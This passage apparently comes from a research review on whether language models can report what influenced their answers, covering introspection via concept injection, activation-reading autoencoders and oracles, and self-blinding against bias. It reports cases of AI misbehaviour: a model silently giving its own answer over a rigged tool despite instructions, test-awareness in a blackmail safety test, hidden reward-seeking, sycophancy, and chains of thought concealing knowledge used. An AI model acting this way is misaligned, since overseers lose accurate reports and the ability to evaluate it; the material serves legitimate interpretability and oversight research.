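| Attribution | A few components of the network account for most of the cue's effect on the explanation | These components matter for producing any fluent text | Other components of the same type, in the same layers and of similar general importance |
| Transport | Copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation changes the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run in which the expert named X′ |
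| Recoverability | A direction in the activations reveals which option the expert named, and editing the activations along it changes the explanation | The information is present but unused, and the edit disturbs the network in some other way | A direction found by the same procedure after scrambling the record of which option the expert named |

A direction is a pattern of numbers that a researcher can measure in an activation, remove from it or add to it. Editing along almost any direction will disturb the output a little, so only the excess over the control counts:

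excess = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I_0)

Here I_C is an edit to whatever is supposed to carry the expert's choice, and I_0 is a matched edit that contains no information about that choice. For the recoverability test, Δ measures how far an edit moves the model's probabilities for the first token of the explanation. It is 0 if the probabilities don't move in the expected direction and 1 if the edit has as much effect as changing the expert's choice itself from X to X′. For example, if I_C scores 0.10 and I_0 scores 0.07, the excess is only 0.03.

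Eftekharizadeh also set a rule for the recoverability test before looking at the final data. The edit must have a clear effect of its own. The control must reproduce less than half of that effect, even at the top of its confidence interval, and its absolute effect must be small.

### What the controls found

The attribution test had worked when Eftekharizadeh applied it to answers. In an earlier trial with a different cue and 35 questions, 24 of a model's 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on its answers. That was 2.85 times as much as matched components chosen at random recovered. For explanations, the best components recovered only 1.85 times as much as the matched ones, short of the required 2. The effect was also too small compared with the variation in the measurements.

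In the transport test, copying in activations from the original run moved the measure by 0.194. Activations from a run in which the expert had named X′ moved it by 0.189. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, whatever they contained. With a better-matched comparison, the difference between the two was −0.0017 (confidence interval −0.041 to 0.022). The 0.194 alone would have looked like good evidence that the explanation reused the decision.

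In the recoverability test, the main one, a direction in the activations reflected the expert's choice with scores between 0.94 and 0.97 (1 is perfect) in the first three models. But editing the activations along that direction had no detectable effect on Qwen3-1.7B's explanations, and its clearest effect on Qwen3-8B's was about 0.01% of the effect of changing the expert's choice. Activations can therefore contain information that, where it is easiest to find, has no measurable effect on the explanation.

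Llama-3.2-3B showed the strongest effect. Removing the direction moved its explanations by 0.0028, or 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's choice. This was larger than the effect of the more usual control, a random direction that resembles typical activations, in all three repetitions. But the direction that Eftekharizadeh fitted to scrambled records reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. If we take 70%, this control accounts for about 0.0020, leaving about 0.0008, which is less than 0.1% of the effect of changing the expert's choice. The control wasn't perfectly matched, because scrambling also changed which options the fitting procedure compared with each other.

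Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh added later under the same rules, passed one version of the test. This version replaced the direction's value with the one it would have had if the expert had named X′, instead of removing the direction. The explanations moved by 0.00047, and the effect exceeded both controls in all three repetitions.

However, the edits along the true direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one, so their size may explain the difference. Also, when the expert's choice changes from X to X′, the expert stops agreeing with the answer the model is explaining, so the model could be responding to the disagreement rather than to the particular option. Removing the direction had no clear effect in this model. Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass, along with both problems, without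 adjusting the rule.

When a result fails its control, Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the model's use of the cue is "not established". This is the right conclusion, because the test covered very little of the network. Each edit changed one direction at one position, in the layer where the expert's choice was easiest to read. In at least three of the four models, that was layer 2 or 3, close to the input. The model might use the information in a later layer, or in a form that no single direction captures. All four models were also small, and their explanations were limited to 48 tokens.

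Even if the model had passed the test cleanly, it could have done so by rereading the sentence about the expert while explaining itself, without reusing any of the computation that produced the answer.

### Planting a concept

Researchers can remove that possibility by adding something to the activations that appears nowhere in the text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), using a method called concept injection. The method tests a simpler ability than explaining an answer, since a model might notice an injected concept and still make up its reasons for an answer. But if models can't report anything about their activations, they can't report what led to their answers either.

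To find a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations as it was about to respond to a request to talk about bread, then subtracted the average activations for other words. He then added the pattern to the model's activations in one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the pattern for bread and α is the strength of the injection. Meanwhile, the model answered a question about whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The researchers had explained in the prompt that they might inject a thought in some trials but not others.

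Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength and in the most effective layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. Otherwise, the model might have inferred the injection from how often it had mentioned bread, as anyone reading its output could.

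An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But the wording of the question mattered a great deal. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the injection.

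The injected pattern might also make a model misread its input, so that "bread" seems to be part of the text. To test this, Lindsey showed models an unrelated sentence, injected a concept into the activations over that sentence, and asked them either to repeat the sentence or to say which word they were thinking about. All the models performed well above chance on both tasks. They could apparently retrieve the words and the injected concept separately, from the same positions in the text. Lindsey adds that the results depended on the prompt, and that the Opus models did much worse if he didn't tell them to answer immediately.

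Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking a model to explain an answer. He asked a model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", into its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. He then repeated the conversation, but injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations before the reply. This time the model was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the pattern after the reply didn't have a similar effect.

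The visible text was the same with and without the injection, so the model's statement about what it had meant depended on its earlier activations, as we would expect of a report. But the model made up its reason, much as people made up reasons for choosing a photograph they had actually rejected. A model's answer can therefore combine a report of an earlier state with a reconstruction of its cause.

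### Detecting a concept or detecting something unusual

Critics accept that models respond to injections but disagree about what the models detect. In Lindsey's main experiment, anything unusual happened only in trials with an injection, so a model that could tell only that something was wrong would seem to detect injected thoughts.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated these possibilities with a third kind of trial. They injected nothing, but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of many detections and few false alarms. When the models could answer only that there had or hadn't been an injection, they often classified the new trials as injections too. When they could also answer that someone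 had manipulated the text, Llama scored close to chance and usually chose "injection", while Qwen favoured "no intervention". Gemma-3-27B had largely reproduced Lindsey's results in the original test, but it also failed the three-answer version.

Singh and colleagues conclude that the original experiment isn't enough to show that models monitor their own activations, but they leave open whether models can do so. They couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey had used. They also accept that a system might correctly represent its own state without knowing what caused it. For example, a person who can't stop humming a tune can report that accurately without knowing where she heard it.

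Singh and colleagues' other objection would apply even to a model that distinguished every kind of trial. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule would be reliable, and its output would depend on the internal state, but the system would not represent that state as its own. They hold that introspection in the strong sense requires such a representation, which accuracy alone can't demonstrate. Even the simple rule, though, would be useful to someone who wants to know what an answer depended on, if it could also identify the influence.

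Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers have calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that received only the input words did at least as well as the models, so success doesn't require reading the activations. When the researchers calculated the labels in a way that broke their link with the meaning of the text, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label. In Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair study, too, outsiders with no access to the participants' mental processes could match the participants.

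Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald found evidence that models have more trouble identifying an influence than detecting one. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, they injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of trials and Llama 3.1 405B in up to 32%, excluding incoherent responses. Neither model made a false report in the 30 or 50 trials without an injection. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 14% of trials, and Llama in at most 13%.

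Qwen's wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Its answer was "apple" in 75% of the 4,733 cases where it named a specific wrong concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the response, while correct answers came as late as 43 words in. When the researchers stopped the injection before the response began, Qwen detected injections about as often but named the concept much less often, especially when the injection was in the middle or later layers. Lederman and Mahowald therefore think the model detects that something is unusual and then guesses. On their account, it sometimes gets the concept right because the continuing injection steers its output toward that concept. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people notice a result and invent a cause.

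They also found that "yes" answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that the researchers had injected a thought into another model as into itself. Even with settings that worked well, injections led it to say 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. But at those settings it reported its own injected thoughts more often than it made any of these false claims. So a tendency to say "yes" to strange questions about injections and new experiences explains some of the apparent detection, but not all of it.

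### Tracing how models detect injections

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, responded to the worry about "yes" answers by looking inside the network. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts.

Injections must do something more complicated than push the model along a single direction towards "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between their patterns, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. In 23% of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times. If injections worked only by pushing the model along a single direction, the opposite push should never have led it to report one.

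They traced detection to two groups of features. One group, which they call gates, is in the later layers and makes the model answer "no". The gates are most active when nobody has injected a concept. An injected concept activates the other group, many different features in the layers just after the injection, which together suppress the gates so that the model can answer "yes".

When Macar and colleagues restored the gates' normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed gate activity into runs with no injection, the model falsely claimed to detect an injected thought up to 25% of the time. This suggests that the model's answer depends on the state of the gates and not on the injection itself.

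This is good evidence that detection depends on a real internal process. But that process detects anomalies, so the result doesn't answer Singh and colleagues' objection that models may be detecting only that something is unusual. The result also supports Lederman and Mahowald's separation of detecting from naming. When the researchers started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, the model named the right concept 58% of the time. Returning the gates to normal reduced this only to 46%.

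Another objection, which Macar and colleagues attribute to Morris and Plunkett, is that an intervention can cause an accurate report even if the report doesn't depend on the state it describes. For example, injecting a pattern for "bread" could make a model say "bread" directly, without the model registering that it was thinking of bread. Morris and Plunkett consider detection the strongest part of the experiment because a pattern for "bread" has an obvious connection to the word but none to the idea that someone has injected a thought.

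The ability to detect injected thoughts seems to come from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma claimed to detect an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. The developers of another model, OLMo, have published versions from each stage. In those versions, the ability first appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and was absent after the earlier, ordinary training on examples of good answers.

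But later training may also teach models to deny having internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, its detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, but it also made false reports in 7.3% of trials without an injection. In a separate experiment, they trained one small adjustment to the network on examples of correct reports, which raised detection by about 75 percentage points for concepts outside its training, with no false reports. They take this as evidence that models already have the ability but rarely use it. Singh and colleagues excluded models trained for the task from their experiments because such training may give a model a new mechanism just for that task.

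There is also evidence that models register injections they deny. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only during the first turn of a conversation and asked about it in the second, so the model had to rely on activations stored earlier. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always denied the injection, but the probabilities the researchers read from its intermediate layers showed that it had registered the injection. Macar and colleagues report that adding accurate information to the prompt about how a model might introspect raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%.

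Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in their larger models. When these models answered "no" despite an injection, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, before falling again in the final layers. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that its activations contain nothing to report. However, Lederman and Mahowald caution that an injected concept can leave traces in the stored activations that researchers can read even if the model cannot recognise them.

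## Can a second model read off what the first one was assuming?

A model may deny an influence that its activations reflect, so some researchers train a second model to read those activations and describe them in English. In the most discussed version, the second model sees neither the question nor the answer, so it can't infer a plausible assumption from the conversation, as a model explaining itself can. But an activation contains a good deal of information about the text that produced it, and the second model also has general knowledge, so its description could still be a reconstruction.

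### From numbers to English and back

Researchers don't know what an activation means, so they can't use right or wrong marks on descriptions of it for this training. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, which announced the method, describes another test. A second copy of the model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and if it succeeds, the description must have kept much of the activation's information.

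The details are in a longer paper by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first network, the verbalizer, starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks it to describe an activation, and the researchers insert the activation itself where one of the prompt's words would be. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs, often called a readout. The second network, the reconstructor, is a copy of the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads only the readout and produces a list of numbers. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the loss:

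L = average of ‖h − r(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the readout, r(z) is the reconstruction of h from z, and ‖h − r(z)‖ is the distance between h and its reconstruction. The reconstructor learns directly from this error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for readouts that lead to a closer match.

Researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

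FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7. The networks for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss doesn't require readable English, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. To guard against this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained both networks on these summaries. During the main training, they also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from that way of writing. In some early runs without the initial training on summaries, the readouts turned into gibberish while the FVE rose. To look for a hidden code in the finished system, the researchers paraphrased readouts, shuffled their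 points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### A Russian user, a remembered answer and a suspected test

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in a foreign language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case it replied in Russian, and the readouts described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian, even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different reply language, the readouts mentioned that language well before the reply began and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training data, searched for it, and found examples with a prompt translated into English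 and a reply left in the original language.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a software tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The readouts suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the problem and then relied on that result. To check, the researchers traced the computation with the method that had found "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin". Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and its final answer drew more on this earlier result than on the tool's output. The readouts also mentioned deception, but only at the answer itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

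Unspoken beliefs about being tested are harder to check. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer is going to replace it and that he is having an affair. In the example Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give, the model doesn't blackmail him and its reasoning never mentions a test, but one readout contains the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can directly check whether the model believed this, so the researchers changed things that should affect such a belief and looked at whether the readouts changed too. They took readouts at 50 random points in each response and flagged the response if any readout referred to a test.

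More than 5% of responses were flagged in 10 of 16 sets of tests. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions, 2 were flagged. The researchers also took the model's activations for a prompt saying it was being tested and subtracted those for a similar prompt that didn't say so. Adding this difference to the model's activations increased the number of flags, and subtracting it reduced them. The researchers then rewrote the prompts in 11 sets of tests to look more like real requests. The number of flags fell or stayed the same in every set, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

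Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that readouts can detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested, but not how strongly the model believes it is being tested. In the blackmail test, the readouts led to fewer flags than the model's own words did.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), the philosophers Šekrst and Geld question what a successful reconstruction proves. They imagine a readout which says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that in this state the model is choosing to put bad news gently. The clause about the words identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs. The clause about bad news describes what the state does. The reconstruction might be just as good if someone deleted this second clause or replaced it with the false claim that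 the model is estimating the reader's social class. Šekrst and Geld compare the readout to a witness whose description lets the police pick out a suspect but doesn't establish what the suspect did.

A readout is the second model's text description of the first model's activations. Šekrst and Geld accept that a clause characterising the first model's state can affect the activation rebuilt from that text. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a readout, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the readout had captured the model's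 belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that the result shows only that the state influenced the choice. They argue that the edit could have had the same effect whether that state was a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards a certain kind of output.

Another of Anthropic's results bears on the objection but doesn't settle it. When the researchers deleted single claims from readouts, losing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than losing a false one. But all these claims were about the input text, for example that it concerned the records of a Korean dynasty, and not about what the model was doing with the text. Losing a false claim also hurt more when the claim was close to the topic, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness and true claims are usually closer.

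Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a good reconstruction isn't proof, because readouts contain many false details and the verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't contain. They advise reading for themes that recur at several points in the text, and they use readouts to form hypotheses, which they then test by other means. Šekrst and Geld approve of this advice but point out that it fails where people most want to use it. A developer can search the training data for the cause of a reply in Russian, but has no comparable way to look up a hidden aim or an unspoken belief.

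Šekrst and Geld are right about what the score guarantees, but how often the two kinds of clause differ in practice is a separate question. If a model's activations when it softens bad news differ from its activations when it only reads bad news, a verbalizer that describes the difference correctly should score better. Other researchers have since tested whether readouts contain this kind of information.

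### Being tested, or seeing something that looks like a test

Šekrst and Geld apply their objection to the readouts about testing. The state behind them might be a belief that the model is being tested, or it might only track how artificial the prompt looks, as a spam filter tracks suspicious wording without any view about the sender. Anthropic's three manipulations don't separate these, because each changes both things together. Two further comparisons would pull them apart:

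| Change to the model's situation | Flags if the state is a belief about being tested | Flags if the state tracks artificial-looking prompts |
|---|---|---|
| From real use to test prompts | More | More |
| Adding the activation difference for "you are being tested" | More | More, if artificiality is part of that difference |
| Rewriting test prompts to look natural | Fewer | Fewer |
| A real student pastes in an exam question, with good evidence that the student is real | Few | Many |
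| A natural-looking request, with good evidence elsewhere that it is a test | Many | Few |

The last comparison needs a control, because evidence about a test also introduces the topic of testing. A model can have that topic in its activations without believing that anyone is testing it. This may already have happened in Anthropic's experiment, since both flagged coding sessions were about designing tests for AI models. Researchers could add conversations about a test that someone else is taking. If these produced as many flags as conversations with evidence that the model itself was being tested, the readouts would be tracking the topic rather than the belief.

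Šekrst and Geld also suggest a test for any characterising clause, using Anthropic's editing method. Researchers would change "the model believes it is being tested" to "the prompt looks artificial" and rebuild an activation from each version. If the two activations were the same, the reconstruction score would be no reason to prefer either wording. If they differed, researchers could add the difference to the model's activations and see how its behaviour changed. They would need to choose a behaviour for which the two wordings imply different results. For example, a model that takes more care when real people could be harmed should take less care if it comes to believe the people are invented, but artificial wording alone need not have that effect.

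### Do readouts show what changed an answer?

A small study by Sood, *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, tests the objection. Sood asked two models for opinions with and without some pressure, such as a statement that most people had chosen C, then used a simple classifier to try to recover three facts from the words in each readout. On survey questions, the classifier recovered the model's answer almost perfectly (at least 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It usually recovered which option the pressure favoured (0.81 or more where Sood could measure this), but it was only slightly better than guessing at whether the pressure had changed the answer (0.58 to 0.60).

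The activations sometimes contained information that the readouts missed. When the pressure was a claim about what most people chose, a classifier trained on one model's activations scored 0.86 at detecting whether the pressure had worked, compared with 0.58 from the readouts. Sood also added a sentence to readouts saying that the user's opinion had moved the model, or that it had not. The true sentence improved the reconstruction no more than the false one did, as Šekrst and Geld would predict. But a sentence that doesn't resemble the verbalizer's own writing might have no effect on the reconstructor, and Sood tested only two of the smaller public systems. On another set of questions, the readouts did much better at showing whether the pressure had worked (0.83 to 0.92), though that set covered only 32 different claims.

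*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines odd behaviour that nobody had planted. Three of its four authors had also worked on Anthropic's original paper. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts. The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with readouts of the model's activations than with the conversation alone, and two other methods of reading activations didn't help either. The readouts almost always mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the cases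 where the edit did change the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues also ran, in effect, an observer control on Anthropic's case studies. They described each behaviour without its cause to two Claude models that were too old to have learned about the paper, and asked each model ten times for five possible causes. For the tool that returned 492, both models' first guess was always that the model being studied had trusted its own calculation. For the replies in foreign languages, faulty training data was among Claude Opus 4.1's first three guesses all ten times and among Claude Opus 4.5's six times. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Even so, an outsider with no access to the activations could have supplied these hypotheses.

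There is better evidence that readouts can reveal information that a model has but doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book, from a sample of text. With almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when judging from readouts of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so a more capable reader wouldn't need the readouts to learn about the writer, but the readouts would still help someone who wanted to know what Qwen had picked up.

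Bazzani and Mossing had less success with influences on answers. After 30 questions in which a black square marked the right option, they used the square to mark a wrong one and checked whether readouts revealed that it had caused Qwen's mistake. The scores stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would otherwise have done. Sood's results suggest that this depends on the kind of influence.

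They also reduced the number of false claims in readouts by having another model reward true claims and penalise false ones during a short final stage of training. But they instructed that model to neither reward nor penalise claims it could not check, including those about the inner state of the model being read. The training therefore made descriptions of the text more accurate but did not directly target the claims that Šekrst and Geld worry about. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose having the second network model the range of activations that would fit a readout instead of a single best guess. They report that this limits the growth of false claims during training.

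The method has done better with secrets that researchers train into a model. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a word, then applied a verbalizer to the difference. They recovered the word for most of the models. Karvonen and colleagues explain that this is easier because a secret word appears nowhere in the conversation, so it stands out in a readout. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the conversation, like the name "max", so a readout that mentions it may only be describing the input.

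### Asking questions about an activation

Other methods give the second model an activation and a question, such as "What is the name of the city?" Patchscopes inserts the activation into a prompt that an ordinary model completes. LatentQA trains the second model on activations paired with questions and answers, and activation oracles are models trained to answer any kind of question.

The second model might answer using facts from its own training instead of the first model's activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) first tested this with questions from earlier research, such as which currency a country has. A Llama model trained with LatentQA answered 64% correctly when given the activations. An ordinary Llama given only the text also scored 64%, and Patchscopes, another method for reading activations, scored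 38%. Good results on such questions therefore don't show that the second model got any information from the activations beyond what was in the text.

Li and colleagues then trained a model on biographies of invented people, so that a reader could get the facts only from that model's activations. When the facts fitted the stereotypes suggested by people's names, the LatentQA reader named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3% of the time. Readers' answers about the shuffled facts matched the name stereotypes better than they matched what the model had been taught.

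They also reversed the arrangement and taught facts about invented people to the reader but not to the model whose activations it read. The readers still answered correctly between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the question and method. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these were probably lucky guesses, but a reader that only translated the activations would have found no answers in them.

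Activation oracles have similar problems. In the post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle that read the activations just before a model's reply could barely predict whether the reply would be A or B (a score of 0.55). It also made up answers to arithmetic problems. It was better at guessing the neighbouring words in a chain of thought than a language model that saw the same text, but it answered some questions more readily when it received no activations at all.

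To check whether the second model's answer comes from the first model's activation, researchers can replace that activation with one from another text and leave everything else alone. If the second model gives the same answer whichever activation it receives, the answer can't depend on the activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a version of this test in which the list of possible answers stays fixed and the researchers see whether the ranking changes.

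A question can also hint at its answer. If a researcher asks whether a model took the user to be Russian, the second model can answer yes because that would explain the reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore prefer readouts, in which the verbalizer receives no such hint. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it produced a made-up, irrelevant reason about memorable brand names. Rewording a question also shifted the oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points.

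### How much to put into words

Even a readout that depends entirely on the activation can be worded too strongly. "The model assumed that the user was Russian" could mean that information about Russian was present in the activations, that this information made a Russian reply more likely, or that the model treated the user as a Russian speaker in general. The readouts support the first claim, since Russian appeared in them repeatedly and other languages hardly at all. The faulty training data makes the second likely. The third doesn't follow, because a model could learn from such data to detect signs of translation and reply in the original language without representing anything about the user.

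To establish the third claim, researchers would have to look at behaviour that the model didn't learn from the faulty data. A model that took the user for a Russian speaker might explain an English idiom without being asked, or give prices in roubles. Schwitzgebel's account of belief suggests the same test for the beer in the fridge.

The verbalizer's rich wording can also come from its training rather than from the activation. It learned to write from summaries in which Claude guessed what a language model would be "thinking about", and the penalty during training keeps it close to that style. If a readout contains "this feels like a constructed scenario", the word "feels" may come from those summaries or from the stories and conversations in the model's original training.

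Šekrst and Geld recommend printing the identifying and characterising parts of a readout separately and marking the second part as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. That would help, but the division isn't always clear. Even a label as simple as "Russian-speaking user" includes a claim about what the state represents. For the rigged tool, a report could say "The answer depended more on the earlier 491 than on the tool's 492." The researchers' trace of the computation supports that statement directly, and it makes no claim about what the model believed or intended.

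## Can a model that has been told the truth say what it would have thought without it?

Fischhoff's students could not answer as they would have if they had never read how the war ended. A researcher can give a language model the same task, then check its answer in a way that isn't possible with people, by starting a new conversation with the same model and asking the question without the information.

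### Asking a model to ignore something

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, made this comparison with GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They used 65 scenarios in which someone has to decide, for example, whether to approve a loan or promote an employee. Eight versions of each scenario mentioned the person's race and gender, and a blind version left both out. The models answered yes or no, and Christian and Mazor calculated how strongly each one leaned towards yes:

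score = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

They then measured how far a model's score with the information was from its score on the blind version. Suppose a model is undecided on the blind version, so that its score is 0. A rise of 1.34 would mean that the probability of "yes" goes from 50% to 79% when the model learns the person's race and gender. These are the average distances from the blind answer:

| What the user asked for | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
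|---|---|---|
| Just an answer | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as you would if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a rewritten scenario that leaves them out | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every request moved the models further from their blind answers. Asking a model what it would have answered if it hadn't known gave the worst results, even though an account free of hindsight requires exactly that answer. Rewriting the scenario didn't solve the problem either, because the original still appeared earlier in the conversation.

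The requests reduced some of the average differences between groups. But a model could treat all groups equally by approving every loan, and its decisions would still be a poor guide to what it would have decided without the information. With each of the first three instructions, Qwen leaned towards yes more than it did on the blind version.

The scores can exaggerate the practical effect. Going from 99% to 99.99% adds 4.6 to a score without changing the decision, so the table doesn't show how many loans a model would have decided differently. A warning about discrimination may also affect an answer regardless of what the scenario says about the person.

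### Consulting a copy

Christian and Mazor also gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a new copy of themselves, which sees only that prompt. When the user asked them to ignore race and gender, Qwen used the tool in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. The prompts they sent did not always hide this information. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but a third of its prompts after this request contained a gendered pronoun.

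For the main test, the researchers therefore gave the models the copy's answer to a properly redacted scenario. Both models usually adopted it. Their answers were closer to the blind ones than with any instruction alone, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

A model that relies on a copy in this way runs an experiment on itself and doesn't have to remember or imagine anything. An outsider with access to the model could run the same experiment. The advantage is that a user can read the prompt to check what the copy was told.

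The models did not always accept the copy's verdict. In another experiment, researchers presented both parties' stories in each of 60 disputes, varying only which party was the user and whose story came first. GPT-4.1's score for a party's position was 9.34 higher, on average, when that party was the user. Telling it not to be sycophantic (not to side with the user just to please them) overcorrected, producing a bias of 5.94 against the user. The researchers then supplied the verdict of a copy that had seen the parties identified only by letters, such as Person D and Person Q. GPT-4.1 accepted this verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't.

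Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. GPT-4.1 had seen its blind copy's verdict when it gave a different one. But its existing bias towards the user could have outweighed that verdict without anything in the model representing this as favouritism.

### What a new copy still knows

Starting a new conversation removes only the information given in the old one. If a model learned the result of an election during training, every copy of it has that knowledge, and a researcher can only tell it to pretend it doesn't.

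Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested such instructions on nine models, using questions from forecasting tournaments. About 200 questions concerned events that were over before the training data of any of the models ended. About 275 concerned events that came too late for all of them. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 and scored each forecast with the Brier score:

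Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gave to an event, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. If the models could set aside what they knew, they should have done no better on earlier events than on later ones. But the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data contains so much about elections and wars.

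The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also looked at events from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most of that period, scored 0.136, which was better than the 0.204 scored by GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, GPT-5.1 did slightly better (0.21 against 0.23). Difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the comparison covers only two models.

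Reading the chains of thought wouldn't have revealed the problem. When reasoning models worked step by step under the instruction, 98.8% of their chains of thought didn't mention later events. Yet these models had a larger advantage on the earlier questions than the other models did (0.097 against 0.067). Liu, Wei and colleagues also found in *ExAnte* that models often use later knowledge despite an explicit cutoff date, in tasks ranging from predicting share prices to generating scientific publications.

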